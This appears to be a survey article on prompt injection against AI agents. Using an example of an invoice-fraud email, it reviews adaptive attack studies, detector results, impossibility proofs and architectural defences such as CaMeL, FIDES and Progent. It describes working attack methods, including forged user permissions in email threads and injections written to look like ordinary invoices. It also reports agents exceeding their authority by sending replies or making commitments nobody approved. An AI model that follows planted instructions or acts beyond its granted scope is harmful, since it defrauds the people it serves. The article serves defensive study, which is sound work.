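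The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search attack in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

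The competition also recorded the share of submissions that worked, but this is a poor measure of protection, even against an attacker with few tries. On a task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, spotlighting apparently raised the share from 28.8% to 43.7%. One likely reason is that the shortest successful injection won a prize, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. The same problem applies to MELON's result, a drop from 11.1% to 0.4% on one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode.

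### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoDojo* that the attackers in the earlier study had too much help, including the defence's internal scores and feedback from human experts. Their own attacker has no access to the model or the defence and learns only how many times each injection worked. They argue this is realistic because a thief who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive.

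AutoDojo starts with injections from existing attacks. A language model reads a ranked list of the attempts so far, suggests why some did better than others, and writes a new injection. AutoDojo tries this injection on several user requests and adds it to the list with its number of successes. The injection has to work across requests because the attacker doesn't know exactly what the user will ask. AutoDojo repeats this loop only six times.

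Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using AgentDojo's bank, Slack and travel tasks. The results for GPT-4o-mini, the most vulnerable of the five, were:

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
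| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

AutoDojo sometimes scores below the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues made it report a newly written injection even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is safer to plan with.

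PIGuard shows the largest change. It stopped every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, and 56.3% on the banking tasks alone. The last four defences in the table limit what the agent can do instead of looking for suspicious text, and they held up better. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent's developers reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2% in their own adaptive tests. DRIFT, another of the four, also uses a language model to judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task, and the success rate of attacks on it more than doubled. CaMeL stopped every attack on this model, but the agent completed only about a quarter of its ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues had left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, because such defences would by design have blocked their attacks in most of the chosen scenarios.

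One of AutoDojo's cases is close to the accounts department's problem. A user asks the agent to pay a bill that the attacker has altered. In the fixed attack, the bill contains a message that openly instructs the AI assistant to send money. PIGuard removes nearly all of it, leaving the agent nothing to act on. The adaptive version looks like an ordinary invoice with a small fee and a notice that the payee's account has changed. PIGuard passes it unaltered. The agent then pays the attacker and reports that the bill is settled.

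### Requests that leave more to the agent

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much they leave open. Some requests name the action and every detail, such as changing the postal address on file to one the user gives. Others name the action but leave details to a document, such as paying a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. A few leave the action itself open, such as doing everything on a to-do list.

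When a user tells an agent to do whatever a document asks, the attacker doesn't need to write anything that sounds like an attack. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user's request was complete, 31.1% when it lacked details and 54.2% when it left the action open. With Protect AI's detector, the success rates were 3.9%, 18.5% and 45.8%.

The last group has only 24 cases, built from four user tasks, so its exact percentages don't mean much. The pattern also appeared in two of the three sets of tasks in a second benchmark, but in the third the agent behaved in much the same way whatever the user asked. The pattern still makes sense, and it matters to the clerk who asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, because that request names the action but leaves the amounts and accounts to the supplier's emails. The clerk could type in each account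 number, but then the assistant would save very little work.

Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept attack success rates at or below 11% in every group. For many of the open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed the agent only to read, which prevented injections from making it change anything but would also have prevented changes the user wanted.

### Old models and generous budgets

These results may not all apply to newer models, which resist attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini even without a guardrail. In the AutoDojo tests, an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the attacker's task in only 1.8% of cases, and adding PIGuard reduced that to 0.8%. The choice of model made far more difference than most of the detectors did. However, in Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search attack succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, which had resisted every fixed attack.

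Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found the full GPT-5 much harder to attack. Their best method succeeded about 5% of the time, although it got through on 30% of task pairs when they counted success in any of four attempts. (Four attempts at 5% could reach 20% at most, so the two figures presumably count success differently.)

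In the most recent study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fixed attacks had stopped working on frontier models by mid-2025 and that attacks by humans have now nearly stopped working too. A stronger automated attacker still succeeds. Gemini 4 Argon resisted it in 87% of scenarios over 150 queries, but in only 66% over the full budget of 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted in just 1% of scenarios at full budget.

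Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google puts around its Gemini models, and their attacker aimed at harmless actions unrelated to the user's task. A model that would refuse an obviously malicious request has no reason to be suspicious of a harmless one, so these figures may overstate the danger of flagrant theft. They may not overstate the danger of attacks that look harmless, such as updating a supplier's record. The results also suggest that a model's good score may not hold against stronger attackers. Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, never beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, but the strongest Gemini attacker did so in 13% of scenarios.

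Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack each detector's confidence score, which an attacker impersonating a supplier would never see. It isn't clear that the scores helped much. When Ma and colleagues gave the AutoDojo attack the scores from PIGuard and the reason for each failure, its success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attack focused on getting past the filter and produced injections that the agent was less likely to follow.

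A better objection is that the attacks take many attempts. When it succeeded, the search attack typically needed 46 queries against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 against MELON on GPT-5 Mini. A service can limit how often a customer tries, or close the account of a customer who keeps sending injections. A thief who sent 46 versions of his email to one accounts department would also probably attract attention.

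But the thief can test his attacks elsewhere and send only one that works. He can download detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and Protect AI's for free. He also needs a good stand-in for the company's model, since Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models didn't carry over to GPT-5. If the company rents its model, he can usually rent the same one, though the provider may notice and ban him. If the company uses an open-weight model, he can run it on his own computer, where nobody can limit his attempts. He still has to guess the company's prompts and tools, so an attack that worked in testing may not get him a payment.

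Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Much of what Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web was of this kind, with most injections following a few stock templates. An accounts department can sensibly use a detector against such attacks, but shouldn't count on it to stop a thief who has tested his email against the same detector.

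## Whether a complete defence is possible

Attacks that break particular defences don't rule out a better one. People who doubt that a complete defence can exist usually argue that nothing in today's models marks which tokens have privileges, an argument Willison (2025) quoted in October. If that were the whole problem, a new kind of model that did mark them could solve it.

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that separating instructions from data isn't enough. In their example, someone requests a travel refund by email and adds that the head of department has approved it. An agent that correctly treats this claim as data must still decide whether to believe it. If it ignores everything in outside messages, it will ignore real approvals too. Many agents also have to follow outside instructions, such as those in skill files. Abdelnabi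 and Bagdasarian therefore see prompt injection as a problem of judging whether an action is appropriate in its context, and use a theory of privacy to analyse that judgement.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum proposed the theory, called contextual integrity, in 2004. It holds that whether someone may pass on a piece of information depends on the norms of the setting. A patient expects a doctor to send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, although the results are the same. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to actions as well as disclosures. For the email about the supplier's bank details, they are:

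- **Sender:** who the request comes from. The email gives the supplier's name, but a thief may have written it.
- **Receiver:** who gets the result of the action. Here that is whoever owns the new account.
- **Subject:** whose data or interests are at stake. The supplier may go unpaid, and the company may have to pay twice.
- **Information type:** what kind of data or action the request involves. A change of bank details is riskier than a change of postal address.
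- **Transmission principle:** the authority for the action. The clerk asked the assistant to pay this week's invoices, which may or may not cover changing an account.

Many injections supply a false value for one of these parameters. Forged system tags misstate the sender, and a false claim that the finance director has approved the change misstates the transmission principle. An attacker can also leave all five accurate and argue that the action is right anyway, perhaps because the supplier can't pay its staff until the money arrives. They can also put a permitted request and a forbidden one in the same message, so that the agent treats permission for one as permission for both.

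Other researchers have identified the same weakness. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark for tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds, and concluded that current defences struggle to tell legitimate influence from manipulation. *ARGUS* (2026) defines a "context-aware" injection as one written for the agent's current task and aimed at a decision that the surrounding material is supposed to inform.

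### Emails that differ in one clause

To test detectors on such attacks, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair have the same body and differ in one clause. One email claims that the recipient's email assistant already has authority to act, while the other makes an ordinary request or says that a reply from the assistant would be fine. Neither email tells the assistant to ignore its instructions.

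The researchers tested two of Meta's detectors on all 8,400 emails. Prompt Guard had an AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had one of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5.

These scores are unsurprising, since the emails contain none of the explicit overrides that Prompt Guard 2 looks for. But even a much better detector would need the user's request to give the right answer, because the assistant should reply to both emails if the user asked it to reply to such messages, and to neither if the user asked only for a summary.

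The next test included the user's request. The researchers gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injections. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

| User's request | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only | Claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
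| Reply | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Reply | Claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails that falsely claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original model. The false claim raised the rate by only three or four percentage points for either model. Both models failed mainly because they didn't distinguish a request for a summary from permission to reply. The system prompt may have contributed, because it included instructions to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user first.

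SecAlign was also worse at reporting attacks. The researchers asked SecAlign and Llama to summarise emails containing 4,300 injections written by people, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. If an accounts assistant ignores an attack without reporting it, the clerk won't know that someone is trying to rob the company. But SecAlign is only one training method, and newer ones may not have this side effect.

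### Forging the user's own words

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let the attacker adapt. They took 150 cases in which the user hadn't authorised a reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails to an assistant running on the same model. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt. After each failure, a third model scored the attempt from 1 to 10 and explained how the assistant had interpreted the claim of authority. The attacker had three runs per case, each with up to 15 attempts, and the attack on a case counted as successful if any attempt worked.

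The original emails had succeeded in 0.67% of cases, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 96.7%. The attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. The researchers had also advised the attacker to put the permission in a forged message from the user, quoted further down the email thread, and that became the most common method.

In one case, the user wanted a summary of emails about staff training, and the attacker wanted the assistant to confirm that the user's department had completed a course. The attacker first forged a message from the user saying that the assistant handled routine acknowledgements. The assistant accepted this but only offered to reply. Next the attacker forged a broader permission, and the assistant objected that a remark about standard HR matters didn't cover a formal audit record. The attacker used that objection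 to work out what the third forgery should permit. It mentioned training confirmations specifically, and the assistant sent the reply.

The best emails also worked on other models without changes, succeeding against GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. These figures probably overstate the danger to a payment system, because most of the replies were routine acknowledgements, the assistant was again told not to ask the user, and newer models may be more careful. Ordinary software could also expose many forged quotations by searching the user's sent mail for the original.

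A second attack relied on arguments, and the researchers told the attacker not to invent permissions. It rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2, even though the GPT-5.2 assistant had instructions to check with the user when unsure. The researchers treat that figure with caution because the attacker sometimes invented a permission anyway.

### Mistakes without an attacker

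Agents can exceed their authority even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets an agent handle one kind of request from a colleague. In one, a finance assistant is allowed to fetch standard reports for a colleague, who later asks it to approve an expense. The assistant should check with the user first. They ran each conversation with and without 1 to 10 legitimate requests before the final one.

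They also wrote 100 email threads that each combined a permitted task, such as creating a ticket, with a request to email an outsider without the user's approval. In half the tests, the user had said that external messages needed their approval.

| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, no history | With history | Unapproved emails sent, no stated limit | With stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
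| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

The history helped Claude much more than the other two models. The earlier requests apparently gave the agents a better idea of what the user had meant to allow. The agents didn't just become reluctant to act, because they still carried out at least 93% of permitted requests. But a history can also help an attacker, such as a thief who controls a real supplier's mailbox and sends several honest messages before the one about the bank account.

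Stating the limit is easier and worked better in these tests. For example, a clerk could tell the assistant never to change bank details without approval, but that wouldn't stop a thief who forges the approval unless the assistant can reliably check it.

### The same information in both cases

Better models might improve all these results. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give an argument that applies to any model, however capable:

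1. Before the agent acts, it has some verified information, such as the supplier's entry in the company's records, and some unverified information, such as the email's claim about a new account.
2. Suppose two situations are possible. In one, the supplier has changed banks. In the other, a thief has written the email. After every available check, the agent has exactly the same information in both.
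3. The agent can base its decision only on that information, so it changes the account with the same probability, *q*, in both situations.
4. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *q* and blocks the genuine change with probability 1 − *q*.

The probabilities of the two errors always add up to 1:

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

Suppose an agent sees the same information whether a change requested by email is genuine or fraudulent, and acts on the request with probability *q*. It then wrongly acts on a fraudulent request with probability *q* and wrongly blocks a genuine one with probability 1 − *q*, so at least one of these error rates must be 50% or more. For example, if the agent acts on a tenth of such emails, it blocks nine-tenths of the genuine changes. If it always makes the same decision on the same information, *q* is either 0 or 1, and it gets one of the two situations wrong every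 time.

A company can still stop every attack of this kind by setting *q* to 0, if it accepts that it will block the genuine changes too. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) describes a defence that comes close to this, guaranteeing that no action that changes something uses a recipient, amount or destination that the user didn't state. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attacked runs on AgentDojo. Such a rule would keep money from the thief, but it would also block an honest supplier's new account until the clerk typed in the number.

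Nothing in the proof is specific to language models. A human accountant who had only the email would face the same trade-off, so the paper's title makes the problem sound more peculiar to AI than it is. The proof also assumes that a deployment contains two situations the agent can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that every deployment does, although they expect such pairs to become more common as agents gain autonomy. The accounts department has such a pair as long as the assistant has only the email to go on.

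### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, set out a different impossibility proof. It concerns wrappers, programs that process each prompt before the model reads it and may rewrite it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts pass through unchanged.
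- **Completeness:** every prompt is safe after the wrapper has processed it.

The proof assumes that each prompt has a score for how far the model's response would depart from acceptable behaviour. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold. The proof also assumes that the score changes smoothly from one prompt to the next, that the prompts form a connected space (one without gaps), and that some prompts are safe and others are unsafe.

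In a simple case, the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score equals its position, and safe prompts score below a threshold of 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. Because the wrapper is continuous, it can't move 0.5 somewhere else while leaving these ever-closer prompts unchanged, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete. The general proof works the same way. A continuous wrapper that leaves the whole safe region unchanged must also leave the region's edge unchanged, and in a connected space there is always an edge.

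This result is weaker than it sounds, because the surviving prompt is exactly at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that if the model gives a polite refusal there, the failure is harmless. They prove a stronger result for cases where the score rises steeply beyond the edge. Let *K* be the most by which the wrapper can multiply the distance between two prompts, and let *ℓ* be the most the score can change per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt. Some prompts remain clearly unsafe if, in some direction from the edge, the score rises faster per unit of distance than

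*ℓ* × (*K* + 1)

If the score can change just as fast in the direction the wrapper moves prompts as in any other, this condition never holds.

The proof does not apply to a wrapper that makes sudden jumps. On the line, such a wrapper could leave every prompt below 0.5 alone and replace every other prompt with 0. It would then be complete and preserve utility, but it would not be continuous. A detector that blocks every document above a threshold makes a similar jump. Bhatt and colleagues also simulated wrappers on a grid of scores measured from GPT-3.5 Turbo. With no defence, 66 cells were unsafe, but a wrapper that could jump far enough left no unsafe cells.

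Real prompts also have gaps between them, because they consist of separate tokens. Bhatt and colleagues fill these gaps mathematically, but the prompt at the edge may then fall between two real texts, so no attacker could send it. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't assume continuity. In that version, a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must give at least two different prompts the same rewrite. For example, if it turns an attack into a harmless request, it gives the same output when someone sends that harmless request directly. Bhatt and colleagues accept this as how such a defence works, not as a fault, but it means that any software that logs or investigates attacks has to see the original prompt.

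The paper lists many defences that its proof doesn't cover, including training, changes to the model's architecture, blocklists, yes-or-no classifiers, output filters and human review. But its introduction names input classifiers among the defences with a wrapper's structure, so readers may think the result is broader than it is. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the mathematics but can't confirm that the assumptions fit real systems.

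The proof's assumption that each prompt has a single score is a particularly poor fit for the thief's email. If an honest supplier sent an identical email, both would get the same score, as they would from a detector.

### What a check can add

Other researchers have proved that some defences do work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that an agent meets the paper's definition of security if the tools an injection could misuse are permanently removed when the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof has exclusions, such as tools whose replies depend on the call. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, proves that if code decides which sources may authorise an action, text from a less trusted source can't authorise one, whatever it says. He could only measure, not prove, how well the model's answers resisted such text,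 and that defence held in 87% of cases under adaptive attack. Such proofs can establish who may cause a payment, but they can't establish whether a claim that a supplier has changed banks is true.

Checking the claim independently can settle that. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that if a trusted verifier tells the agent whether the action is appropriate, the two situations look different to the agent, so their theorem no longer applies to that pair. The agent can then change the account if somebody has confirmed the new details and refuse otherwise.

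An imperfect check can still help a great deal. Suppose a phone call confirms 98% of genuine changes and wrongly confirms 5% of forged ones. If the agent acts only on confirmed changes, it carries out 5% of the attacks and blocks 2% of the genuine changes. The two error rates add up to 7%, compared with 100% without the check.

But each check covers only some claims. A digital signature can show that an email came from the supplier's mail system, but it won't reveal that a thief has broken into the supplier's mailbox. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while any verification method covers only some of them.

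Asking a person works only if that person has, or can get, information that the agent lacks. The clerk can immediately spot a message forged in the clerk's own name, but doesn't know whether the supplier has changed banks. Someone who reads only the same email before approving the payment can't judge that any better than the agent can. To find out whether the change is real, the clerk has to contact the supplier another way, such as by calling the phone number already on file.

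## Restricting what a deceived agent can do

If the accounts assistant has only the thief's email to go on, better judgement can't reliably protect it. A company can instead assume that the model will sometimes believe the thief, and build the rest of the system so that the mistake does little harm. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted content, it must be impossible for that content to trigger a harmful action. Every design that comes close to this goal also removes some of the agent's abilities.

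### Least privilege and sandboxes

Under the principle of least privilege, which is decades older than language models, a program gets only the access its job requires. The accounts assistant needs to read the invoice mailbox and pay suppliers, but it doesn't need to change their bank details. Staff can make those changes, which are rare. If the assistant lacks permission to make them, the thief's attack fails at the call that updates the record. But if the payment tool accepts any account number, the model can still put the thief's number in the payment. A safer tool accepts only a supplier number and looks up that supplier's account.

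A list of permitted tools can still be too coarse. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and renews it so that work can continue. The payee and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover a single task, and limits enforced as close as possible to where an action takes effect, such as a spending threshold in the payment system.

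OpenAI also suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing the agent can do before a person or another system has to decide. If the accounts assistant can pay up to $20,000 at a time with no daily limit, its maximum completed effect is as many $20,000 payments as it can make before anyone notices.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses software can reach. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes one built for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Software called gVisor intercepts each agent's requests to the operating system, so a planted command can't easily reach the rest of the machine. A separate program holds the passwords and keys and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never has them. Network rules let each agent contact only the addresses on its own list.

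The company had good reason to build this sandbox. An audit had found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file, and every program on another agent's machine could read that agent's credentials file. The sandbox barely slows the agents, since it adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Maiti designed the system, and matches each known attack to a control to argue that the system covers them. Maiti's account is therefore better evidence that a company can run agents this way than that the sandbox withstands attackers.

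Sandboxes work well against planted commands, like the one that made GitHub Copilot download malware. They protect an accounts department much less, because its assistant needs access to the payment system from inside the sandbox.

### The lethal trifecta

Some permissions are fairly safe alone and dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of these:

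- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

An attacker can then plant an instruction to find the data and send it. EchoLeak met all of these conditions, with an image address as the route for sending data out. Willison lists more than a dozen similar attacks on commercial products since 2023 and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, makes it easy for people to combine tools from different sources themselves, and no vendor can block the route for them.

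The trifecta is easy to remember and check, but it covers only data theft. An assistant with no way to send messages could still pay the thief who writes to the accounts department. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledges this gap and credits Meta with closing it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) replaces the power to send data out with a broader one. Within a session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these properties:

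- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside.

Meta's guidance requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation", for an agent that needs to process untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change state or communicate externally. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions meant to turn an email assistant against its owner. The developer can remove the untrusted input by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, or remove its access to private data by running it in a test environment without real mail. The developer can also restrict what it sends by allowing only trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

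The original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data, since planted text can still make it change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes access to any system that matters, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things, such as files in a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend mostly on how B is interpreted, and a developer who takes B to mean only "private data" will misapply it.

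The accounts assistant has all three properties because it reads strangers' email, uses the payment system and moves money. Under the rule, it therefore can't work alone. Meta admits that some of the most wanted uses fit the rule badly, such as background jobs where stopping for human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

The rule is also blunt because it applies to a whole session. After the assistant has read one supplier's email, the rule treats paying an account given in that email the same as paying one that has been on file for ten years. Finer designs control which values the untrusted text can affect.

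### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collect six designs that do this, and apply them to ten kinds of application.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Almost nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted content | Change the content of those calls |
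| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted content | Falsify values that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted content | Falsify values inside the program |
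| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect whatever the model did before the deletion |

Map-reduce suits a job such as finding this month's invoices among many files and emailing them to the accounts department. A separate model checks each file to see if it is an invoice, and a later step sends the files identified as invoices. An attacker who writes a malicious file can get that file sent, as they could with a fake invoice, but can't make the agent read or send anything else.

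Context minimisation is meant to protect an application from attacks by its own users. If a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to offer a huge discount, the application turns the request into a database search and then deletes the request. The model writes its reply from the search results alone.

The protection a fixed plan gives depends on the tools it uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, and the assistant plans to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. An injection in the calendar can change what the email says but not who receives it. An assistant that tidies files, however, might plan to use general commands for finding and moving them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could then make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive while still following the plan.

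Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in April 2023. The privileged model, which has the tools, never receives untrusted text. It can call a quarantined model to summarise an email, for example, but it gets back only a name for the summary, such as "$email-summary-1". It can use that name in a command to the application to display or send the summary, and ordinary software fills in the text.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a flaw in this design. For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but someone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then follows the user's request but sends the document to the attacker. The same problem arises when the assistant takes an account number from an email.

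### CaMeL, line by line

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by the Google DeepMind researchers, proposed CaMeL to fix that flaw. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before anything reads untrusted content. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their history. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy, then allows the call, blocks it, or asks the user for approval.

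Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay this week's invoice from a supplier, Marlow Paper. The privileged model might write this program:

```
1  emails  = search_mailbox(supplier="Marlow Paper", days=7)
2  invoice = query_quarantined_llm("Find the invoice number and amount",
                                   emails, output_schema=Invoice)
3  account = get_supplier("Marlow Paper").account
4  make_payment(account, invoice.amount, invoice.number)
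```

The company's policies always allow the searches in lines 1 and 3, but they allow a payment only if the account number comes from the supplier file and the amount matches a purchase order.

Line 1 returns the genuine invoice and the thief's message about a new account. The interpreter stores them as *emails* and tags them as coming from outside. The privileged model has already written the program and doesn't receive them.

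**Line 2** passes both messages to the quarantined model. The thief may well deceive this model, but it has no tools and can return only an invoice number and an amount. The interpreter records that *invoice* derives from *emails*.

**Line 3** reads the account number from the company's supplier file, so the number has no link to the emails.

**Line 4** proposes the payment. The interpreter finds that the account comes from the supplier file and that the amount, though it came from an email, matches the purchase order, so the money goes to the old account.

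The thief gets nothing, because the program has no line that changes the supplier's record and his email can't add one. If the supplier really has closed its old account, the payment fails and the clerk has to resolve the problem.

Now suppose the clerk adds that the assistant should use any new bank details the supplier has sent. Line 3 becomes:

```
3  account = query_quarantined_llm("Find the bank account to pay",
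                                   emails, output_schema=AccountNumber)
```

The quarantined model returns the thief's account number, which is in a valid format. The dual LLM pattern alone would let the payment go out. But CaMeL's interpreter has recorded that *account* derives from *emails*, so line 4 breaks the policy. The interpreter refuses the payment or holds it for the clerk, depending on how the company wrote the policy.

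It would treat an honest supplier's new number the same way, because the tags record where a number came from, not whether it is right. The policy also should not require a trusted source for every value, because the amount on line 4 would then fail too, and the assistant could never pay an invoice that arrived by email.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks where data comes from, but its model plans one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trustworthy, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

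When the agent combines data, the result inherits the restrictions on every source. If one document is open to Ann, Ben and Carla and another to Ben, Carla and Dev, text based on both is open only to Ben and Carla. If any source is untrusted, the result is untrusted. The same rule applies to the conversation, so after the model reads the thief's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential tool calls.

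An agent that read its mail directly would therefore soon be unable to do anything. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted tool results in variables, which the model can pass to other tools without reading. Unlike the original dual LLM pattern, it hides only data that would change the conversation's label, so the model can still read a trusted supplier record.

If the model needs information from a hidden email to continue, it can query a quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed format. The label also records the answer's type, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted email while rejecting free text. An attacker can still make the yes or no false, but can't use it to pass along a new instruction.

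Hiding the text in variables lets the agent get more work done while the policy checks are on, but it doesn't stop the attacks by itself. When Costa and colleagues switched off the checks, every design they tested, including FIDES, let some attacks through.

### Progent

Progent is closer to ordinary least privilege. It checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. A language model writes the rules and can update them during the task, but ordinary code does the checking. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent and FIDES requires adopting a new planner.

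The proxy is convenient, but it checks a call's arguments without tracking where they came from. A rule that allows payments only to a list of known accounts would stop the thief, but a rule that allows the assistant to update Marlow Paper's record would accept his account number as readily as a genuine one. CaMeL and FIDES could treat both numbers as untrusted without anyone listing the good accounts in advance.

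### Results on AgentDojo

All three systems have results on AgentDojo.

| System | Agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | None of the kinds it is meant to stop | 77%, against 84% undefended | Narisetty and colleagues |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | None | 8% more than a basic planner | Costa and colleagues |
| FIDES | o1 | None | 16% more than a basic planner | Costa and colleagues |
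| Progent | Not stated | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | – | Narisetty and colleagues |
| Progent | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2%, down from 25.8% | 27.1%, down from 45.2% | Narisetty and colleagues |

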